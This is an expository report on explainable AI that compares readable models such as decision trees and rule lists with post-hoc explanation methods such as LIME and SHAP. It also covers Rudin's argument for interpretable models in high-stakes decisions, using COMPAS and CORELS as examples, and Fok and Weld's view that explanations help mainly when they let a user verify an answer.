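# When an explanation of a model's output is adequate: simple models, checkable results and checks against domain knowledge

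## What it means for an explanation of a model's output to be adequate

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to give people reasons for the outputs of computer models. These models are learned, which means that a computer fits them to records of past cases instead of a person writing out their rules. Lenders, hospitals and courts use them to estimate who will repay a loan, who is ill and who will be arrested again. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the estimate. Researchers have long disagreed about what that person needs to know first, partly because the word "explanation" has two different meanings.

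Three invented cases bring out the difference.

A bank uses a model that consists of three yes-or-no questions. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? Do the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income? Has the applicant been in their current job for less than two years? One applicant answers yes to all three, and the output is "refuse".

A program takes a picture of a large maze as input. It outputs "this maze has an exit" and draws a path from the entrance to the exit.

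A neural network takes a chest X-ray as its input and outputs "disease present".

The loan officer can read the whole model and see exactly how it reached the refusal, but cannot tell whether the applicant would have failed to repay. If the bank refuses the loan, it will never find out. The person with the maze cannot see how the program found the path, but can trace it with a finger, and if it never crosses a wall, the maze has an exit. The doctor can neither follow the network's arithmetic, which is far too long, nor confirm its answer from the film, because no mark on the film would prove disease in the way that the path proves an exit. The doctor could order further tests, but that comes close to making the diagnosis without the network.

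### Why this output, and is it right?

An explanation can show why a model produced an output, or it can show whether the output is right. The loan officer knows exactly why the model produced its output but has only weak grounds for judging whether it is right about the applicant. The maze path is enough to establish whether the output is right, but it doesn't show how the program works. Much confusion arises when people ask for one kind of explanation and get the other. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanation" in machine learning usually refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

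Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, distinguished between explaining how a program calculates a figure and why it makes a recommendation, well before modern machine learning. He was working on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows asked questions aloud as they ran the program. Some asked how it calculated a figure. Translating the code into English can answer that question. But one asked why it recommended a temporary cut in the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The code did not contain this medical reasoning because the program could calculate doses without it.

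Swartout wrote the missing knowledge down separately in what he called a domain model, which held the causal relations and classifications that a textbook on the subject would contain. The term can also cover any knowledge of a subject, such as physical laws or clinical guidelines, that someone can state without mentioning the learned model. Swartout could draw on the reasoning of the people who design such programs, but a neural network has no designer who reasoned through its rules.

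Even an accurate explanation of a model can leave users worse off if they lack the domain knowledge to check it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, these patients would have received less of it. A doctor who could see the asthma rule would know why the score was low, but would need medical knowledge to see that acting on it was dangerous.

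Whether an explanation is adequate depends on what someone intends to do with it. An engineer looking for faults and a doctor with one patient may need quite different explanations. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun argue that anyone proposing an explanation method should name the decision it is meant to improve, as Hullman describes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* On their account, an explanation can help directly, by giving information about the world, such as the probability that an output is correct, or indirectly, by showing how a model uses its inputs so that a person can compare this with their own understanding.

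When a person must accept or reject a single output, a natural standard for an explanation is that it helps them accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance. A more demanding standard is complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld (2023) use this standard in *In Search of Verifiability* and argue that explanations meet it only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer.

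### Models that people can follow and models that they cannot

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction. Training uses past data to set the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. An input's features are the separate pieces of information in it, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel.

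The bank's model is a decision tree. Each question about a feature splits the cases into branches, and each branch leads either to another question or to an output. A training procedure can choose the questions automatically. A typical one searches the available features for the question that best separates the past cases (here, borrowers who repaid from those who did not), then repeats the search within each branch.

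A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on the training data. Each step is easy to understand, but a network can have millions or billions of weights, few of which mean anything alone. Anyone with the code can inspect every number, but Gambhir and colleagues consider understanding the result possible in principle and hopeless in practice, like predicting the output of a random number generator by reading its program.

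Lipton distinguishes simple models from complex ones by simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Simple models, such as a shallow tree or a short list of rules, are small enough for this. No person can follow the computation of a complex model in full.

A model's type does not determine whether a person can take in the whole model. A deep decision tree may have thousands of branches, and Lipton notes that such a tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that following one case down a large tree may take only a few steps, even though nobody could take in the whole tree. Researchers who want simulatable trees therefore have to keep them small, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does by capping their depth. A random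 forest takes an average or a vote over many trees, often hundreds, so nobody can hold the whole forest in mind, although a person might be able to read any one tree.

The word "simulatability" can mislead because it has two uses. Lipton applies it to models, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) applies it to explanations, meaning how far an explanation helps a person or another program predict a model's outputs.

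### Explanations produced after training

When a model is too complex to read, people often train it anyway and then use a separate method to describe it, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Most such methods are local, meaning that they explain one output rather than the whole model. The most common local explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each feature for its part in the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known feature attribution methods.

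*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one weight per word or patch, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of words or patches keeps the sum short enough to read. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

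SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess when none of the features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Since each change can depend on the order, a feature's SHAP score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. The number of feature combinations doubles with every extra feature, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

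*Shapley Values*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a small example. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, when its average prediction is €310,000. The attribution divides the difference of −€10,000 among four features:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Park nearby | +€30,000 |
| Area of 50 m² | +€10,000 |
| Second floor | €0 |
| Cats banned | −€50,000 |
| Total | −€10,000 |

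The score for the cat ban is an average over many combinations of known and unknown features, so the owner cannot conclude from the table that allowing cats would add €50,000 to the predicted price. In one of the combinations that the chapter works through, the ban lowers the prediction by only €10,000. The scores also do not show whether €300,000 is a sensible price.

Attributions can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the subject. The attribution was useful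 because any reader already knows that "Posting" has no bearing on atheism.

An attribution is less useful to the doctor with the X-ray. For images, it is usually a heat map over the pixels, and Rudin objects that such a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In her example, the map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a transverse flute. The doctor would have much the same problem with a heat map that had a bright patch over one lung.

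### Faithful, plausible and checkable explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if a knowledgeable person finds it convincing. A program that learns to imitate human explanations could produce highly plausible ones with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees.

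An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would make them distrust the model's answer. Yet the highlights would misdescribe the model's reasoning every time. An experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions therefore cannot show that those explanations are faithful.

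The maze path doesn't describe how the program works, so the question of faithfulness doesn't apply. Fok and Weld liken the path to a certificate, a term from the theory of computation for extra information that makes an answer quick to check. For example, nobody has a fast general method for colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by going through the links once. An output is verifiable when the user can confirm that it is right with less work than solving the problem alone.

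One answer may have a certificate when the opposite answer has none. If the program had output "this maze has no exit", it would have had no path to draw. A drawn path that runs through a wall shows only that this path fails, since another might succeed.

### A tangle of terms

The words "interpretability" and "explainability" are common in the literature, but their meanings vary. Gambhir and colleagues, who are physicists, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for mapping the model onto knowledge of its domain. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, nearly reverses these definitions, using "explainability" for the mechanisms of a system and "interpretability" for what its output means in context. NIST is now revising the framework that contains its definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg use the words interchangeably,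 and Lipton concluded that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning.

It is safer to avoid both words and say specifically what is meant, whether a simple model, a faithful explanation or agreement with a domain model. The word "explanation" is harder to avoid. An explanation of an output is information given to a person about either why the model produced it or why it is right, so the word is clear only when the writer specifies which.

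### Four views of what is enough

Rudin holds that people should use simple models for high-stakes decisions, because only a simple model supplies an explanation that matches what it computes. Fok and Weld hold that decision-makers benefit from being able to check the result, and that an account of the model is largely irrelevant. A third view is that people are justified in relying on a model without any explanation if it has a good enough record on realistic tests. Lipton raises this possibility when he asks whether trust is anything more than confidence that a model will perform well. The last view, which has roots in Swartout's work, is that people must test a complex network's behaviour against a domain model, because they cannot read the network and can rarely check its outputs directly.

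Some of the disagreement is mathematical. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it strictly reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be, and they prove that many popular methods fail this test for complex models. If that result carries over to practice, attributions can do little to explain a network that nobody can read. Other points are empirical. Rudin reports that simple models often match complex ones on data with meaningful features, whereas Gambhir and colleagues treat readable models as less flexible. It is also unclear how well people understand the simple models they can read, or how reliably they spot wrong answers that they can check. Test results are open to doubt too, because the classifier that relied on "Posting" had passed its test.

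The law may require something different. Lipton observed in 2016 that new European rules included a proposed right to explanation for people affected by automated decisions, and that nobody had settled how to prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing".

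## The view that only a simple model can be validly explained

People usually explain a complex model by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs and offering the simpler model as the explanation. LIME's short weighted sum is one such model, fitted around a single input. Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019 that this is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions, and that simple models should be used instead.

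### From imperfect copies to simple models

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." If a simpler model used to explain a complex one matched it on every possible input, nobody would need the complex model. So an explanation that people keep alongside a complex model must differ from it on some inputs.

If an explanation matches a lender's model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model in about 100 of 1,000 applications. A loan officer looking at a single application cannot tell whether it is one of those 100. Rudin concludes that the officer cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot use it as a reason to trust the model.

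An officer who could run both models would notice when their outputs differed. But two models can also produce the same output in different ways, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is recidivism prediction, which estimates whether police will arrest a released prisoner again. Most models for this task use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce the outputs quite well with a rule such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the original model does not use race.

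Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to study COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But Rudin argues that COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still call its dependence on race unclear.

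Her remedy is to use a model that people can read in the first place. Its own computation is then the explanation, so the two cannot come apart. Rudin even suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. (A black box, in her usage, is a model that is either too complicated to understand or secret.)

The first step of Rudin's argument, that an explanation must be either a perfect copy of the model or wrong, holds only for explanations that reproduce the whole model. A statement about one output, such as "this application would have failed whatever the applicant's age", can be exactly true and much shorter than the model. The argument therefore counts against approximate copies, but leaves open whether anyone can find useful exact statements about a complex model.

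### Three rules against a secret score

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of an opaque score that a simple model could replace. The company that sells it, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret. The score runs from 1 to 10 and draws on more than 130 survey questions, including how often the person has moved house in the past year.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, looked for a readable alternative. They took ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and ran a program of their own called CORELS, which learns short lists of rules. One of its lists predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years:

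1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. It looks like something a probation officer might have jotted down, but CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

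share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS builds them rule by rule. For each unfinished list, it calculates a limit on how good any completed version could be, and it drops the list if that limit is worse than the best complete list so far. When no unfinished lists remain, the program has proved that no other list made from the same set of conditions scores better on the training data.

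To compare CORELS with COMPAS, Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts. For each part, they trained CORELS on the other nine, then tested both systems on that part. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest.

| | COMPAS | Short CORELS lists |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 130 survey answers | Age, sex, prior offences |
| Can outsiders read the model? | No | Yes |
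| Mean accuracy on the ten test sets | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Standard deviation across test sets | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The half-point gap between COMPAS and the rule lists is much smaller than the variation between test sets, so the two are tied. Both are wrong about roughly one person in three. Random forests and several other methods did no better on the same data. How often simple models match complex ones elsewhere is a separate empirical question.

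Both also raised more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones. Readers can see a likely reason in the rule list. It uses only age, sex and prior offences, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more prior offences (4.4 against 2.6). Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read it, not that their lists are fair.

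A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that if 1% of the entries in COMPAS surveys were wrong, more than half of all surveys would contain an error. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73% for 130 entries and about 3% for three. Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Outsiders can do little to catch such mistakes, and *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists the difficulty of confirming that the inputs are correct among the main problems with secret scores. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) lists people with significant criminal histories whom COMPAS rated a low risk for violence. Without the formula, it is hard to tell whether such a rating comes from a mistyped entry or from the formula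 itself.

People can still make mistakes when using an open model. Angelino and colleagues mention another risk score, the public safety assessment, which has only nine factors and a published formula. Officials have miscalculated this score too, in serious criminal trials, and a lawsuit followed.

Rudin acknowledges a weakness in using COMPAS as evidence for her wider argument, which is that COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. A three-rule list performs as well as COMPAS, which is a good reason to doubt that courts need a secret score. This result is weaker evidence about a neural network that nobody could understand even if all its weights were published.

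### A loan tree worked by hand

An even smaller model than the CORELS list shows what people can do with a model they can read. Suppose a bank decides on loans with two questions:

- Is the applicant's income at least €40,000? If so, approve.
- If not, does the applicant have a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

One applicant earns €31,000 and has no guarantor. The answers to the income and guarantor questions are both no, so the output is "refuse". If the applicant's sister agrees to act as guarantor, the income answer is still no, but the guarantor answer becomes yes and the output changes to "approve".

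The applicant could have predicted both outputs before applying. The tree also shows that earning another €9,000 would change the output, and that paying off a credit card would not, because neither of its questions concerns debt. Rudin contrasts this with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the output, such as having $1,000 less debt. There may be several such changes, and the lender does not know which would be easiest for this person, whereas an applicant with the whole tree can see them all and choose.

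The applicant can also contest the output. If the true income is €41,000 and a clerk typed €31,000, the applicant can show that the error caused the refusal. If the true income is €31,000 and the clerk typed €13,000, the application would still be refused after the error was corrected.

The bank can also correct the model. A loan officer who reads the tree will notice that it approves someone with an income of €45,000 and ruinous debts. The bank can add a question about debt and work out exactly which applicants the change affects. If it retrained a neural network to fix the same fault, it would have to run tests to find out which other outputs had changed.

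### How small is small enough

A person can clearly work through two questions or three rules. Larger models are harder to judge, because Lipton's test of simulatability requires only that a person finish the calculation in "reasonable" time. Lipton admits that this is subjective, but argues that because human capacity is limited, any disagreement should stay within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since ten rules and ten thousand rules are only three orders of magnitude apart. Rudin cites a narrower limit from psychology, that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

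Trees quickly exceed that limit. When every question has two answers, each extra level can double the number of endpoints, called leaves. A tree three questions deep has at most 8 leaves, one six deep has at most 64, and one ten deep has at most 1,024. Besides capping the depth, researchers can search directly for small trees, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does with a program called GOSDT, or penalize each additional rule, as CORELS does.

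In each case someone has to pick a number, and there is no agreed way to check that it is low enough. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. It measured simulatability as the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly.

Some decision trees far exceed any plausible limit on size. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) trained one with 9,969 nodes (questions and leaves together) and a depth of 60. A clerk could still follow one case through it, but finding every change that would reverse the output, or spotting an absurd rule, would mean going through thousands of branches. For those purposes the tree is as opaque as a neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine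 Learning* (2020) likewise notes that if there are too many rules, a person cannot work out a decision by thought alone, however simple each rule is.

The big tree still has one advantage over the network. The path a case takes records exactly how the model reached that output, and it leaves out most of the tree. Rudin describes a lending model with this kind of structure, which refuses a loan if any one of many combinations of conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of missed payments. The full model might have hundreds of combinations, but the bank needs to show a refused applicant only one that applied. An auditor checking whether the model is sound would still have to read them all.

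Rudin defines an interpretable model broadly, as one that obeys constraints suited to its subject. Size is the wrong measure for photographs, because a model that used only seven pixels would be useless. Her example is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Adding them up is the last step of the computation, but a deep network calculates the similarities, so nobody could work out the output by hand. Rudin and colleagues accept that some models are only partly interpretable, and for most tables of data they prefer models that people can follow in full. The argument from imperfect copies best supports these fully readable models.

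### Conditions on the path that the output does not need

Even a tiny tree can yield a misleading explanation. The applicant with an income of €31,000 and a guarantor got the loan by a path with two conditions, low income and a guarantor. A bank that read out the path would say, "We approved you because you have a low income and a guarantor." But the low income did not help, because anyone with a guarantor gets the loan.

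Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use a tree with exactly this structure to question whether decision trees explain themselves. They compare the path with what can be called a minimal sufficient reason (their term is "PI-explanation"). This is a set of the applicant's feature values that meets two conditions:

- Every input with those values gets the same output, whatever its other values are.
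- The guarantee fails if any one of the values is removed from the set.

In symbols, let *f* be the model, *v* the applicant's input and *S* a set of features. *S* is sufficient if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every input *x* that agrees with *v* on all the features in *S*. It is minimal if no smaller set inside *S* is also sufficient. The loan tree has four possible cases:

| Income at least €40,000? | Guarantor? | Output | Conditions on the path | Minimal sufficient reason |
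|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approve | High income | High income, or guarantor |
| Yes | No | Approve | High income | High income |
| No | Yes | Approve | Low income, guarantor | Guarantor |
| No | No | Refuse | Low income, no guarantor | Low income, no guarantor |

Putting the guarantor question first would only move the problem, because an applicant with a high income and no guarantor would then get the loan on a path that included the lack of a guarantor.

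Izza and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of conditions. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least one of *m* conditions, and a tree reproduces that policy exactly. Whichever condition the tree tests first, meeting it leads to approval, and failing it leaves the same problem with one condition fewer. Someone who meets only the last condition is therefore approved on a path that tests all *m*, although the *m* − 1 failures did not matter. That path is *m* times as long as the reason for the approval, which is the last condition alone.

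The repair is simply to try removing the conditions on the path one at a time, dropping each one if those that remain still rule out every path to a different output. In the loan tree, the only path to refusal requires low income and no guarantor. "Has a guarantor" rules out that path on its own, so the income condition can be dropped. The guarantor condition has to stay, because "low income" alone does not rule out refusal.

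Needless conditions are common in practice. In 2022 experiments, Izza and colleagues trained trees on dozens of public datasets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI. The latter is built to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one unnecessary feature. In the Interpretable AI tree for lending data, 73% of paths did. In the ITI tree with 9,969 nodes, one path was 48 steps long, though nine features were enough. Removing the unnecessary features took a fraction of a second per tree on average.

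Trees that researchers have made as small as possible can also have paths with unnecessary features. One published tree for recidivism data has only five paths, and three of them contain an unnecessary feature. A 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes reaches the output "yes" on a path that includes the juvenile record, although age and prior offences are enough to determine that output.

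In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) extend the criticism to rule lists. The CORELS list above, for example, predicts no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with one prior offence, because none of its three arrest rules applies to her. Her sex and record are enough to explain the prediction. The first arrest rule covers only men, and the other two require at least two prior offences, so a woman with one prior offence gets the same prediction at any age. A reader could easily include her age among the reasons, even with the whole list in view.

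Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable, if that means giving short explanations. This seems too strong as an objection to Rudin. A path with needless conditions is still a true account of the computation and still guarantees the output, although it can suggest to an applicant that a low income counted in their favour. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves see good reason to use trees and rule lists, because a computer can quickly find exact minimal reasons for their outputs, which is hard for a number of other model types.

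The result undermines the idea that a simple model needs no separate explanation. A person reading the model may miss the best reason for an output, and a second procedure then has to extract it. Such a reason is also an exception to the claim that "Explanations must be wrong", because it is exactly true without being a copy of the model.

### Easy to read and still wrong

A more basic objection is that people can fully understand a simple model that is wrong about the world. The standard example is the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death. Angelino and colleagues caution that their rule lists are predictive models, not causal ones, and that nobody should use them to make policy.

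Their own results show that a readable rule may reveal little about a person. When they allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it produced an even shorter list, the same one in all ten rounds of testing. This list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three, and otherwise predicts no arrest. Its accuracy is again comparable to that of COMPAS. For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the three-rule list predicts another arrest because he is young and male, while the shorter list predicts none. Both lists are fully readable and about equally accurate, and neither gives a reason to prefer its prediction about him.

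Rudin expects cases like this. She calls the collection of models with nearly the best accuracy the "Rashomon set" and thinks it is often large. She sees this as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. That is reasonable for the person who picks the model, but the 19-year-old might reasonably object that his prediction depends on the choice.

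Defenders of simple models reply that people can see the errors and correct them. Rudin and colleagues say that a readable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to. Rudin's best evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these led to significant improvements. Rudin is describing her own project and gives no figure for the improvement, but a one-off accuracy test would miss the benefit she describes.

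In Rudin's medical example, a neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which referred to the type of X-ray machine. Rudin says an interpretable model would have revealed this, "or even an explainable model". If so, a post-hoc explanation can sometimes catch such errors too.

The reply also depends on the reader knowing the subject, as the asthma case showed. A reader can find a bad rule in a model without learning which outputs are wrong. A judge may know the CORELS list by heart, and know that it is wrong about one defendant in three, without knowing whether it is wrong about the defendant in court.

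Rudin and colleagues think a model probably does not need to be interpretable when people can verify or modify its output, as a doctor can when a program outlines the chambers of the heart.

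## The view that a result the user can check needs no account of the model

Rudin treats outputs that people can verify as an exception to her rule. Fok and Weld argue that explanations can do little to help with any other outputs. When a person has to accept or reject a recommendation, they argue, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and whether it is faithful to the model is "largely irrelevant".

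They make this claim only about situations where a person has a single case, gets a recommendation and perhaps an explanation, and then makes the final decision. They accept that engineers debugging a model or auditors inspecting one may need a faithful account of it.

The argument for this view starts with someone who is told only "this maze has an exit" and has no way to check. They can accept everything the program outputs and be exactly as accurate as the program, or ignore it and be exactly as accurate as they would be alone. Neither policy is more accurate than both the person and the program. Someone who also sees the path can keep the right answers, reject the wrong ones and work only on the mazes where the program failed.

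Fok and Weld acknowledge that people can sometimes use what they know about a machine's record to decide when to rely on it, without an explanation of the output. An experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because it often goes wrong there. A doctor who knows that a model rarely gives false positives might accept its positive results and examine its negative ones more closely. The thesis therefore concerns what explanations can add to this kind of knowledge.

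### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Two examples in the paper explain a program's answer by highlighting text, but the highlights let the reader check the answer in only one of them. In that example, a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which is all the reader needs. In the other, a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced it. Those highlights could be faithful to how the program reached its answer, but the answer is wrong, because the review starts by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. To find that out, the reader has to read the review, which the program was supposed to make unnecessary.

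Simple models have the same problem. Fok and Weld point out that the weights of a large linear model show how it reached an answer, but that nobody can use them to verify the answer.

An unfaithful explanation can still be adequate. People often solve a problem by a hunch and then write out a careful argument for the answer. The argument misdescribes how they found the answer, but it may still be an excellent reason to accept it.

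Spotting a bad reason does not show that the result is wrong, either. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor should distrust the diagnosis. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

Because the thesis says "to the extent", a defender could claim that any explanation that improves decisions helped a little with verification. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would improve decisions without giving anyone a way to check an answer. Either this signal counts as verification, which makes the thesis close to true by definition, or it is an exception to the thesis. The thesis works better as a prediction about the explanations people actually build. In Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments, only explanations that allowed verification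 clearly produced complementary performance.

### Problems that are hard to solve and quick to check

The three-colouring problem shows that a solution can be much easier to check than to find. In a network with 20 points and 30 links, there are 3²⁰ ways to colour the points, or about 3.5 billion. Clever methods avoid trying most of them, but every known method becomes too slow to be practical on some large networks. Checking a finished colouring takes 30 comparisons, one for each link. Doubling the size of the network raises the number of possible colourings to about 12 billion billion and the number of comparisons to 60.

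A computer can solve a huge maze quickly, so mazes are not hard in this technical sense. People still find them hard, and this argument depends on the person's effort.

An explanation can help a user check a result fully, partly or not at all. If a program highlighted only 90% of the path, the user would have to find the rest, but Fok and Weld expect that the highlighting would still save enough work to be useful. No explanation can help if the outcome is unrelated to the recorded features.

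Fok and Weld describe the maze task as verifiable on one side only, because a bad path does not show that the maze has no exit. That limitation comes from using paths. A program could support the answer "no exit" by shading every square reachable from the entrance. If walls completely enclose the shaded area and the exit lies outside it, the exit cannot be reached. For colouring, nobody knows a kind of proof of impossibility that is always short. Four points that are all linked to one another prove that three colours are not enough, but many uncolourable networks contain no such group.

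A small change to the question can make a certificate insufficient. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the program must name the exit nearest to the entrance. A path to the recommended exit shows that it can be reached, but not that it is nearer than the other two. They conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, but strictly speaking, the user would still have to trust that no shorter path to the other exits exists.

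A complete certificate for this question would put a number on every square. The entrance gets 0, and neighbouring squares with no wall between them never differ by more than 1, so nobody can reach a square numbered 46 in fewer than 46 steps. If the program draws a 40-step path to one exit, and the other two exits are numbered 46 and 52, the first exit must be the nearest. But the user has to check the numbers across the whole maze, which could easily take longer than comparing a few likely routes.

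### What the user has to know

A person who does not know that a path may not cross a wall cannot check a maze. Psychologists met the same issue when they studied how groups of people solve problems. In 1980 Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos introduced the term "demonstrability" for the degree to which someone with the right answer can show the others that it is right. As Fok and Weld report, it has four conditions:

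1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for dealing with the problem.
2. There is enough information for a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution.
4. The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that on mathematical problems of this kind, a group needed only one member with the right answer. A model that supplies certificates could fill that role. The third condition still depends on the user, so a proof that serves a mathematician as a certificate may be useless to almost everyone else.

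Fok and Weld class loan decisions and recidivism prediction as "judgmental" tasks, a category that also includes questions of taste. This seems slightly wrong, because whether a borrower repays is a matter of fact, though the bank learns it a few years after deciding on the loan. These tasks fail the second condition because nobody has enough information when they have to decide.

### When checking pays

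Fok and Weld give a small numerical example. A program sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. Avery, working alone, is right 80% of the time. The program's explanations let Avery tell perfectly whether each answer is right, so Avery keeps the right answers and solves the other cases alone. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right and *h* the probability that the person is right, and assume that their errors are independent. The team's accuracy is then

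*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

So a program that is wrong nine times out of ten raises Avery's accuracy by two percentage points and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

Their calculation ends there. The arithmetic below, which extends it to include the effort of checking and checks that sometimes fail, is original to this report.

Suppose a check costs *c* and solving a case alone costs *s*. The person checks every answer and has to solve a share 1 − *p* of the cases as well, so the average cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*s*. This is less than *s* only if

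*c* < *ps*.

If Avery takes ten minutes to classify an image, the check saves time only if it takes less than one minute. If the program were right 90% of the time, any check shorter than nine minutes would save time.

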